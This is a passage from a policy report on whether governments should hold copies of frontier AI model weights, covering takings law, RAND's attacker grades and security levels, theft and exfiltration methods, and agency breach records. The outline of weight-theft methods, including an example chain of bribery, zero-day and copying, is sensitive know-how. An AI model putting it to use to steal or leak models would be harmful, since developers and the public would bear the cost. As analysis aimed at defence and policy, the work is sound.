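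Monsanto could not get an injunction to stop the agency, because it could claim compensation afterwards. This is the least reassuring part of the decision for an AI developer, since the Constitution may make the government pay for disclosing a secret but usually won't prevent the disclosure.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that there are limits to which secrets a legislature can take by announcing its terms in advance, though *Monsanto* appears to allow this for almost any secret. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and state officials could publish the lists if they thought this might benefit public health. The companies had spent heavily on their recipes and on keeping them secret. Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted the terms by continuing to sell cigarettes in the state, as in *Monsanto*'s third period.

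The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the disclosure requirement. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella rejected the comparison with pesticide registration, reasoning that permission to keep selling an ordinary lawful product was not a special benefit that the state could trade for a company's secrets. He also stressed that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and doubted that the law was well designed to improve health.

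The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a programme that made raisin growers give the government part of their crop. The government cited *Monsanto*, but the Court replied that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, was not a special government benefit. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not demand free printed copies of a small publisher's books, because the publisher's copyright did not depend on supplying them and so it got nothing in return.

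### A statute that demands weights

Suppose Congress passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill unchanged and the Energy Department took a copy of a model's weights. If officials only tested the model and kept the file secret, the developer would have a weak claim under *Monsanto*, because the secret would keep its value. *Valancourt* might still help the developer, since the government would have taken a copy without paying for it. But that case concerned printed books, and courts might treat a computer file differently. Any compensation could also be small if the file stayed secret.

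The developer would have a much better claim if the department gave the model to another company, or ran it for its own work instead of paying for a licence. The government would reply that the law had promised nothing, as in Monsanto's first period. But Monsanto could have kept its data and gone without registration. The bill would give an AI developer less choice, because the duties it imposes begin with the training run and apply whether or not the model is later released. A model trained before the bill became law would be a particularly awkward case, because its developer would have spent the money without any warning.

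Congress could reduce these problems by requiring disclosure only from companies that want permission to release a high-risk model, which would make the exchange more like pesticide registration. The MONITOR Act's licensing system is closer to this than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is. Courts would still have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a dangerous product, such as a pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins, so the statute should contain detailed findings about the danger. It should also apply only to models whose training begins after it passes.

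The statute should limit officials to testing the model and make the government pay to run it for any other purpose. It could let companies comply by giving officials access on company premises, and let officials take a copy only after explaining in writing why that access would not be enough. It should also set a deadline for deleting the copy. Sending any payment dispute to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the United States, would make it harder for a company to block the whole programme.

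Under *Monsanto*, a promise of confidentiality gives the company a claim if the government breaks it. Refusing to make the promise just to avoid such claims would be a mistake, because companies would resist every request, and the government would save money only if it expected to disclose their secrets.

Disclosure laws must also satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the law gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before punishing them for refusing it. A fine of $1 million a day that starts before any such review would be open to the same objection.

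The Takings Clause would do little for a company whose weights a foreign spy stole from an agency, because it generally covers the government's intentional acts and not its carelessness. The company could sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that law excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government would probably argue that how much to spend on security is such a decision. If Congress wants agencies to pay for losses caused by poor security, it will have to write a specific right to compensation into the disclosure statute.

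### Regulation AT

Financial regulation offers a precedent for the political fight over a demand like this. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American derivatives markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Computers were placing many of the orders in these markets, and a faulty program could disrupt prices within seconds. The rules would have required some trading firms to keep their algorithms' source code and give the CFTC and the Justice Department access to it on request, like ordinary business records. At the time, the CFTC generally needed a subpoena to obtain source code.

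Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, since a competitor who read it could copy a strategy or trade against it. They also doubted that the agency could keep it safe. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a Republican commissioner, pointed to breaches at other federal agencies and argued that the subpoena process let owners challenge a demand before they had to comply.

In November 2016, the CFTC proposed a compromise that would require staff to have either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners to obtain source code. Giancarlo still opposed it because he considered a vote by the agency's commissioners a poor substitute for a process that firms could contest. He became the CFTC's chairman the following year. In 2020, the agency withdrew the proposed rules and adopted broader principles that require exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading but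 give the agency no new access to source code.

The withdrawal left the CFTC's subpoena power intact, so the firms had defeated only routine access. A subpoena can work well after a market crash, when investigators know which firm's code they want and have months to get it. It suits testing AI models before release much less well, because a tester with a 30-day window could lose all of it to a dispute over one request.

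Trading code is also a better comparison for AI training code than for model weights. An expert can learn a trading firm's strategy by reading its code, and could learn an AI developer's methods by reading its training code. But stealing a model requires a copy of its weights, not just a look at them. An AI law could therefore let officials use a model routinely, but require senior approval and a quick hearing before a judge when they want to read the training code or take a copy of the weights.

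## How a state could steal weights and training secrets

Most of the terms used to discuss AI model theft come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It grades attackers, lists methods of attack and sets five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5.

### Five grades of attacker

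RAND grades an attack by the people, time and money behind it. "OC" stands for operational capacity.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Maximum budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
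| OC3 | Criminal gang, or an insider at the company | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading intelligence agency, on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders have far less money than a gang, but they share its grade because they start with access to the company's systems.

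A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so stealing one through an OC4 operation would be cheap by comparison. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Nobody outside those governments knows whether frontier models are among the few OC5 targets, but the NSA's wish for access to every model suggests that a rival agency would make them a high priority.

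### Thirty-eight methods

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine families:

- Running unauthorised code: using a software flaw to take control of a computer. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- Stealing credentials: tricking staff into giving up passwords, or finding passwords that someone left exposed.
- Breaking access controls: attacking the login or encryption system itself.
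- Going around access controls: finding a badly configured server, or a copy of the data with weaker protection.
- AI-specific attacks: exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or imitating a model by collecting its answers.
- Reaching isolated data: tapping cables, or picking up the signals that equipment gives off.
- Physical access: anything from planting a small device to an armed break-in.
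- Supply chain attacks: tampering with a product the company uses, or going through a supplier.
- Human intelligence: bribing or blackmailing staff, or getting an agent hired.

A real theft would probably combine several of these methods. A foreign agency might bribe a contractor for a login, use a zero-day to get from the contractor's laptop into the company's network, and then copy the weights from a research server that the company guards less closely than its main store.

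RAND's experts scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They judged eight methods infeasible for the three lower grades but feasible for states, so a company that defends itself well against criminals may never have prepared for those eight methods.

The experts disagreed much more about states than about criminals, so the top of the scale is much less certain than the bottom. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

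The theft method that matters most for government custody is searching for a less secure copy of the weights. RAND warns that such a copy lets a thief take them even if the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive.

### Where the leading developers stand

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly good corporate practice, applied thoroughly. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and a thief has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

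Companies don't publish their scores, so the estimates are rough. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Lisa Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people trying to make the top level achievable. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 and credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network.

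If these estimates are right, the leading developers can probably stop a criminal gang but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is fairly consistent with this. The company aims to be highly protected against "most attackers", but says it can't guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little work on the physical security to match. It aims to improve security broadly by July 2027.

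*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first version of detailed requirements for Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

### Getting two terabytes out

A thief who reaches the weights still has to remove them. Take the two-terabyte model from earlier and an internet connection that carries 100 megabits per second:

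2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 16,000,000,000,000 bits

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

The transfer would take about 44 hours, so a thief who started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon. If the developer stored the model at 4.25 bits per parameter, the transfer would take about 12 hours.

A developer can make this much harder by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. With a cap of one megabit per second, the two terabytes would take 185 days to transfer. RAND's SL4 includes a hardware-enforced cap, but its experts disagreed about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

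A bandwidth cap seems better suited to an overseer than to a company, because a few dozen testers reading text need very little bandwidth, while a popular product has to send answers to millions of customers. But a cap would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

Training details take up much less data than weights. If the 12-page training summary from the earlier FOIA example contains 36,000 characters at one byte each, it is 288,000 bits long. The cap that delays theft of the weights by six months would delay theft of the summary by less than a third of a second.

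A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. One training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to pass on. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

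The researchers kept the five grades of attacker but expanded the list of attack methods to 44. Six apply only to insights, including reading over someone's shoulder, getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation and learning them from former employees. They also split the security levels into two scales, WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights, because a company might protect one better than the other. Older references to "SL3" normally mean weights.

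A stolen insight is worth less than stolen weights to a thief who wants to use a model immediately. It takes chips, data and skilled engineers to exploit, and rivals may discover it themselves within months. But it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of

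2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A state that stole a year's worth of methods could reach the same performance with a little over a third of the computing power. This would be especially useful to a country that can't buy enough advanced chips.

The workshop's 20 experts considered human intelligence the greatest threat. They also rated several methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that defending against states required expensive physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost.

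The main defence is to divide the secrets so that no one person knows all of them. At ISL2, a company informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

An agency that accepts training details but refuses the weights avoids holding the most valuable single file, but the details may be harder to protect. The agency could lock weights in one well-guarded room, whereas training details tend to spread into emails, meeting notes and draft reports, and officials remember them after changing jobs. Having officials read the material on the company's premises also protects training details less than it protects weights, because an official can easily remember a good idea.

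The risk is greater when an official compares several developers. An official who reads training records from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learns secrets that those companies would never share with one another. The top level of compartments is meant to prevent this. A foreign intelligence service might learn more by recruiting that official than by recruiting a senior researcher at any one of the companies.

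The agency can limit the damage from a theft by asking narrower questions. For example, to judge whether it can trust a model's chain of thought, it needs to know whether the company trained the model against a monitor, but it probably doesn't need the rest of the training recipe.

### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved unauthorised use, leaked code and imitation, but no stolen weights.

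However, RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model's weights, and possibly a second. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from copies the developers had deliberately given to outsiders. An overseer's copy would also be held by an outsider, though a government should be able to guard it better than a university or a customer could.

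The leading criminal case involves training details. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, none of which required hacking. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. Ding began in May 2022 while developing ties with Chinese technology companies. Google has one of the world's most experienced security teams, but it discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023. According to Thiergart, Ding took more than 500 documents. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

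Outsiders have also reached internal systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, reportedly by guessing the model's location.

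The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same breach. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to obtain a key to its models. Access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included a version of Mythos Preview without filters to block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It could cut the intruders off because they had used the model without taking its weights. If they had copied the weights, that response would have been too late.

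In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The summary also reports that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. Anthropic made similar accusations in September, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the accused. This kind of extraction, called distillation, works against any popular product, whether or not a government holds the weights.

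The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly. RAND notes that the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years. National security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Models that find software flaws

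RAND's grading assumes that a sophisticated attack needs many skilled people, but AI models can now do some of their work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The attackers in its cases used Anthropic's less powerful models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

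*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. An organisation that installs security updates monthly could once expect to be ahead of many attackers, but now it may be exposed for weeks.

Victims may not notice an attack by a model, either. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations the models broke into during tests in 2026 had not detected the intrusion.

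These changes weaken the security estimates above. RAND defines a level by the attackers it can stop, so the same defences can fall to a lower level as attackers improve. If ten criminals with good models can do what once took 100 specialists, a company with every SL3 measure on RAND's 2024 list may no longer have SL3 security. A stolen model could also make the next theft easier, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos.

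Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and their advantage is that they can examine their own systems freely. But they benefit only if they can fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

### The risk from a second copy

Suppose one site that holds the weights has a 5% chance of a successful theft each year and another has a 3% chance. These figures are purely illustrative. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a thief succeeds at one or both sites is

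1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 0.0785, or about 7.9%

That is the right calculation if thieves attack both sites. A thief with the resources for only one operation would choose the weaker site, which changes the result:

| | Company alone | Company and agency, thief attacks both | Company and agency, thief attacks the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 5%, agency 3% | 5% | 7.9% | 5% |
| Company 3%, agency 5% | 3% | 7.9% | 5% |

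If the agency is more secure than the company, its copy adds between 0 and 2.9 percentage points to the total risk. If it is less secure, its copy adds between 2 and 4.9 points, and in the worst case the total risk is more than two and a half times what it was.

The two risks probably aren't independent. If both sites use the same software, one zero-day could open both, and the overlap would bring the combined figure below 7.9%. But a thief who breaks into the agency might also find the company's security plans and use them to attack the company. The agency's risk would also rise once foreign intelligence services learned that it had the weights, so a figure based on its past breaches could be too low. If the agency held models from three developers, one theft could expose all three.

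Keeping the copy for less time would help. If a 5% yearly risk is spread evenly, the risk over a 30-day test is

1 − 0.95^(30/365) ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%

A thief could already be inside the agency's network when the weights arrive and could copy them within days. The agency should therefore search its own systems for intruders before accepting any weights.

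## How well agencies have kept company secrets

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of the largest American banks, had an intruder in its email for about 21 months before anyone noticed. The breach is the closest known parallel to a theft from an AI overseer, because OCC examiners collect confidential files from companies that compete with one another.

### The bank regulator's email

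The OCC supervises 1,010 institutions, and its banks hold about two-thirds of all American bank assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Examiners make an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it, according to a letter to the Treasury from the securities industry group SIFMA and three other trade associations (2025). Banks often replied by email because it was convenient.

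On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC that a service account, which is used by software instead of a person, was interacting strangely with staff mailboxes. The account had an administrator's powers, so whoever controlled it could read other people's mail. The OCC confirmed the intrusion and disabled the account on 12 February. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) traced the logins to a commercial service that hides a user's location. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts by the time the account was disabled. According to the trade groups' letter, the hackers probably had access to about 148,000 emails, starting in roughly May 2023.

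The OCC (2025) announced the incident on 26 February and said it had no indication of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails contained "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of banks. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Sagalow (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that many banks first heard of the breach from the press in April. The letter to chief executives is dated 14 April, 61 days after the OCC confirmed the intrusion, whereas banks must report serious incidents of their own within 36 hours.

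Robertson and colleagues reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had paused electronic file sharing with the OCC. Banking Dive confirmed JPMorgan's pause with its own source and noted a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had done the same. Citi changed nothing because it had not been sending classified information by email. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, but the trade groups said openly that institutions had disconnected from the OCC and paused transfers of sensitive information. They also complained that some examiners kept asking for files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

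Unlike a bank, which can't refuse to cooperate with its regulator for long, an AI developer can leave a voluntary testing programme. A similar breach at CAISI could therefore end the agency's access to unreleased models.

The banks eventually got much of what they wanted. The *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued in July, lets a bank identify documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and the detailed results of security tests. Examiners then consider reading them at the bank or on its systems instead of collecting copies, though they can still take a copy if their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to notify banks affected by a material breach within 72 hours of identifying them. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

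SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) proposes that firms not share their most sensitive security material at all, including the results of simulated attacks. Examiners would then have trouble telling whether a bank is secure. AI developers could make the same argument for withholding their internal tests for dangerous capabilities.

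The OCC had another security problem in February 2026, when a researcher acting in good faith found a flaw in the portal that banks use to send it files. The OCC took the portal and related systems offline, fixed the flaw within a day of the report and found that nobody had taken any data (OCC, 2026). It had asked the security company Mandiant to review the same portal in April 2025.

Official security ratings would have done little to help a bank judge the danger. The OCC reports that its inspector general's security audit rated it Level 4, the second-highest level, for fiscal 2025, although the intruder was in its email for the first four months of that fiscal year. It also cites an independent assessment from April 2025 that found no advanced intruder on its on-premises network, but the stolen emails were in Microsoft's cloud. A developer should therefore ask about the specific system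 that will hold its files.

### Chemical plants, company accounts and vaccines

In January 2024, an intruder breached a system run by CISA, the government's cyber defence agency. The system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, held security plans and vulnerability assessments for high-risk chemical plants, and details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. On 19 January, CISA ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. Within a week, the intruder had installed a remote-control program on the Ivanti device that protected the chemical system, and used the program several times over two days.

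CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys. But CISA couldn't rule out unauthorised access, and it did not notify the companies until June. The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so the companies could not respond by withholding new submissions, and CISA still held their old ones. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could likewise leave the government holding copies of model weights after its programme expires.

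The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which American public companies file their accounts. In 2016, hackers broke into the part companies use for practice filings, and some companies had practised with their real results. According to charges the SEC brought in 2019, traders used the stolen files to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, making at least $4.1 million. The SEC did not disclose the intrusion until September 2017.

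After the disclosure, stock exchanges asked the SEC to delay a planned database of American share trading, and the SEC refused. In 2019, however, it relaxed a plan for investment funds to send it their holdings every month, letting them wait until 60 days after the end of each quarter. The information would then be older when the SEC received it, and so less useful to a thief. An AI overseer could similarly limit the training records it holds by asking for them only when it needs them to answer a question.

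In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that intruders had accessed documents about the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. It later emerged that they had accessed Moderna's documents too. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Russian hackers had been inside the agency's systems for more than a month. In January 2021, some of the documents appeared online, and the EMA found that someone had altered some of its internal emails in ways that could undermine trust in the vaccines.

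Pfizer and BioNTech continued with their application, and the EMA recommended approval less than two weeks after announcing the breach. The companies had little reason to stop, because they couldn't sell the vaccine in the EU without approval. The altered emails suggest a risk to AI oversight beyond the loss of secrets. Someone who stole a draft test report could change the results before publishing it, and the agency might have to release confidential details to prove the published version was false.

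### The Commerce Department

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has had several breaches. In 2006, attackers operating through Chinese servers forced the department's export-control bureau to replace hundreds of computers. In 2013, NIST took its public database of software flaws offline after finding malicious software on two of its servers.

The 2020 intrusion was part of a larger operation. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the Russians exploited a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Commerce Department confirmed a breach at one of its bureaus, which Reuters identified as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Reuters also reported that the hackers had monitored staff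 emails for months.

The financial industry responded by setting up a working group with the Treasury and its regulators. The working group recommended better data protection in 2022, but the trade groups complained in their 2025 letter that regulators had not carried out the recommendations. The federal courts, whose filing system holds trade secrets from lawsuits, acted faster. In January 2021 they began accepting the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and storing them on a stand-alone computer system.

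In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. A federal review board found that the hackers had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department discovered the intrusion into its own email because it had paid for more detailed logs than most customers received. Better security at Commerce might have revealed the theft sooner, but Microsoft's failure made it possible.

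As far as the public knows, none of these intrusions exposed an AI developer's secrets. The government didn't announce CAISI's predecessor until November 2023, so there were no test reports to steal. But the intrusions show that foreign intelligence services were interested in the department before it had any frontier models to test.

The department's Census Bureau did better in January 2020, when attackers exploited a known flaw in its remote-access servers. They created accounts, but the bureau's firewalls blocked their attempt to keep control of the servers from outside. The inspector general found no intrusion into the census systems. However, the bureau took more than two weeks to notice the attack.

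### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the Treasury disclosed that intruders had used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, a company that provided the department's remote technical support. Bloomberg later reported that the intruders had reached more than 400 computers and 3,000 files, including material on foreign-investment reviews. Companies in these reviews must give the government confidential details of their deals.

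In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency is part of the Energy Department, which would test AI models under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The department said that the attack had affected very few systems and that it knew of no loss of classified or sensitive information. It partly credited its use of Microsoft's cloud, since the flaws affected only copies of SharePoint that customers ran themselves, though the OCC's earlier breach had come through the cloud.

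The European Commission, which can demand weights under the EU's AI Act, had a smaller incident in January 2026. Attackers reached the system that manages its staff's mobile devices and may have obtained names and phone numbers. The Commission said it had contained the attack within nine hours.

By late November 2026, breaches of government bodies were occurring almost daily. SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that one attack affected about 125,000 Canadian documents. In the United States, hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said that classified systems were unaffected, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026).

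On the same day, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed unauthorised access to some of its systems. Investigators had found no evidence that the intruders reached the main database of reports, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026).

Even if FinCEN's main database is safe, other agencies have bulk access to it. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an audit from earlier that year, which found that FinCEN had not documented or periodically reviewed why those agencies needed bulk access. Several had no signed agreement with FinCEN. Copies of a CAISI test report could likewise be shared with other agencies without a documented need or a signed agreement.

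Greig cites reports that the hackers in the CIA case used Artex, a Chinese-made platform that can use any large language model to automate several stages of an intrusion. If those reports are right, the current danger may be greater than the older cases indicate, because most of the attackers in those cases had to carry out these stages themselves.

### Agencies with better records

Some agencies have held valuable commercial secrets for decades without any publicly known loss on this scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear plants and holds confidential details of how they work. In 2012, hackers published contact details for more than 100 nuclear experts, but the agency said the details came from an old server and included no confidential inspection data.

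The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial chemical plants under strict confidentiality rules. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters in The Hague. The officers had equipment in the boot of a car for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The organisation needed the Dutch intelligence service to stop them.

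The US Patent and Trademark Office, another part of the Commerce Department, normally keeps patent applications secret for 18 months. It also holds thousands of inventions under national security secrecy orders. There is no well-known case of hackers stealing its unpublished applications. However, between 2020 and 2023 it accidentally exposed the home addresses of about 61,000 trademark applicants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar record with drug companies' manufacturing methods. But that record may be partly luck, because in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 87 security weaknesses in a handful of the FDA's systems.

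Classified networks seem to have resisted outside hackers better than ordinary ones, but they have a worse record with insiders. In 2016, a CIA programmer named Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network and gave them to WikiLeaks. An internal CIA review estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 17 times as large as the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples. At about the same time, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of the NSA's hacking tools, which criminals and foreign states soon used in attacks around the world. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools.

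### Who noticed, and what the intruders wanted

The victims often learned of these losses from someone else:

| Loss | Approximate time before discovery | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OCC email | 21 months | Microsoft |
| CIA hacking tools | One year | The public, when WikiLeaks announced them |
| Commerce email, through SolarWinds | Nine months | A private security company |
| SEC practice filings | Up to five months | The SEC |
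| Commerce Secretary's email | One month | The State Department |
| CISA chemical system | Three days | CISA |

All but one of these could have lasted through a 30-day model test. The CIA's reviewers admitted that if Schulte had secretly given the tools to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known they had been taken.

This record can't show how likely an agency is to lose a secret, because there is no count of the secrets that stayed safe and some failures stay hidden. For example, hackers whom investigators linked to China had access to computers at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, between 2010 and 2013. A congressional committee concluded in 2016 that officials had concealed the breach to protect the nomination of the agency's chairman.

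The record doesn't show that agencies are worse than AI companies. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google went on for about 19 months before the company found them, almost as long as the intrusion at the OCC. Anthropic, like the OCC, learned of its contractor breach from an outsider. Federal agencies must report major incidents to Congress, while a private company can often keep a theft of its own research quiet, so the public may hear about a larger share of the government's failures.

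The cases give a clearer idea of what is most exposed. Apart from the CIA and NSA tools, the intruders mostly reached emails, shared documents and files that companies had sent through a portal. An AI overseer would probably keep its test reports, descriptions of safeguards and notes on training methods in the same places. Model weights are too large to travel that way. Even if each of the OCC's 148,000 emails had averaged one megabyte, which is generous, the total would have been

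148,000 × 1 megabyte = 148 gigabytes

This is about 7% of the two-terabyte model, whereas a test report could leave in a single email.

Test reports in an email inbox are probably more exposed than model weights on an isolated network, though Schulte copied his files from an isolated network.

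## Holding model weights in a government facility

A government facility that holds a frontier model needs a shielded building, an isolated network, vetted staff and chips that protect the weights while the model runs. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public list of requirements. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to it. The standard adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies already use. However, it is a first draft written for companies that build models, and some of its rules are poorly suited to an overseer.

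### Preparing the site

The standard keeps the weights in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building (unlike a secure enclave, which is part of one processor). The weight enclave sits inside a larger network that has no outside connection. People on the larger network can send prompts to the model and read its answers, but only machines in the weight enclave can access the weights.

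The building follows the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms containing their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, usually without windows. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Computers give off faint radio signals that a skilled eavesdropper can interpret, so the room needs shielding, and so do the racks that hold the weights. The standard asks for 100 decibels of shielding on each rack, which reduces the power of a signal by a factor of

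10^(100/10) = 10,000,000,000

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether every rack needs that much.

The standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Important operations on the weights also need approval from two people. Private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and the standard leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough. An agency can use its own security clearances, but it would still need the two-person rules, because Joshua Schulte had a clearance when he copied the CIA's hacking tools.

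The draft concentrates on work that has to begin years in advance. The task force behind it wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. A government host would have a head start on some of this work:

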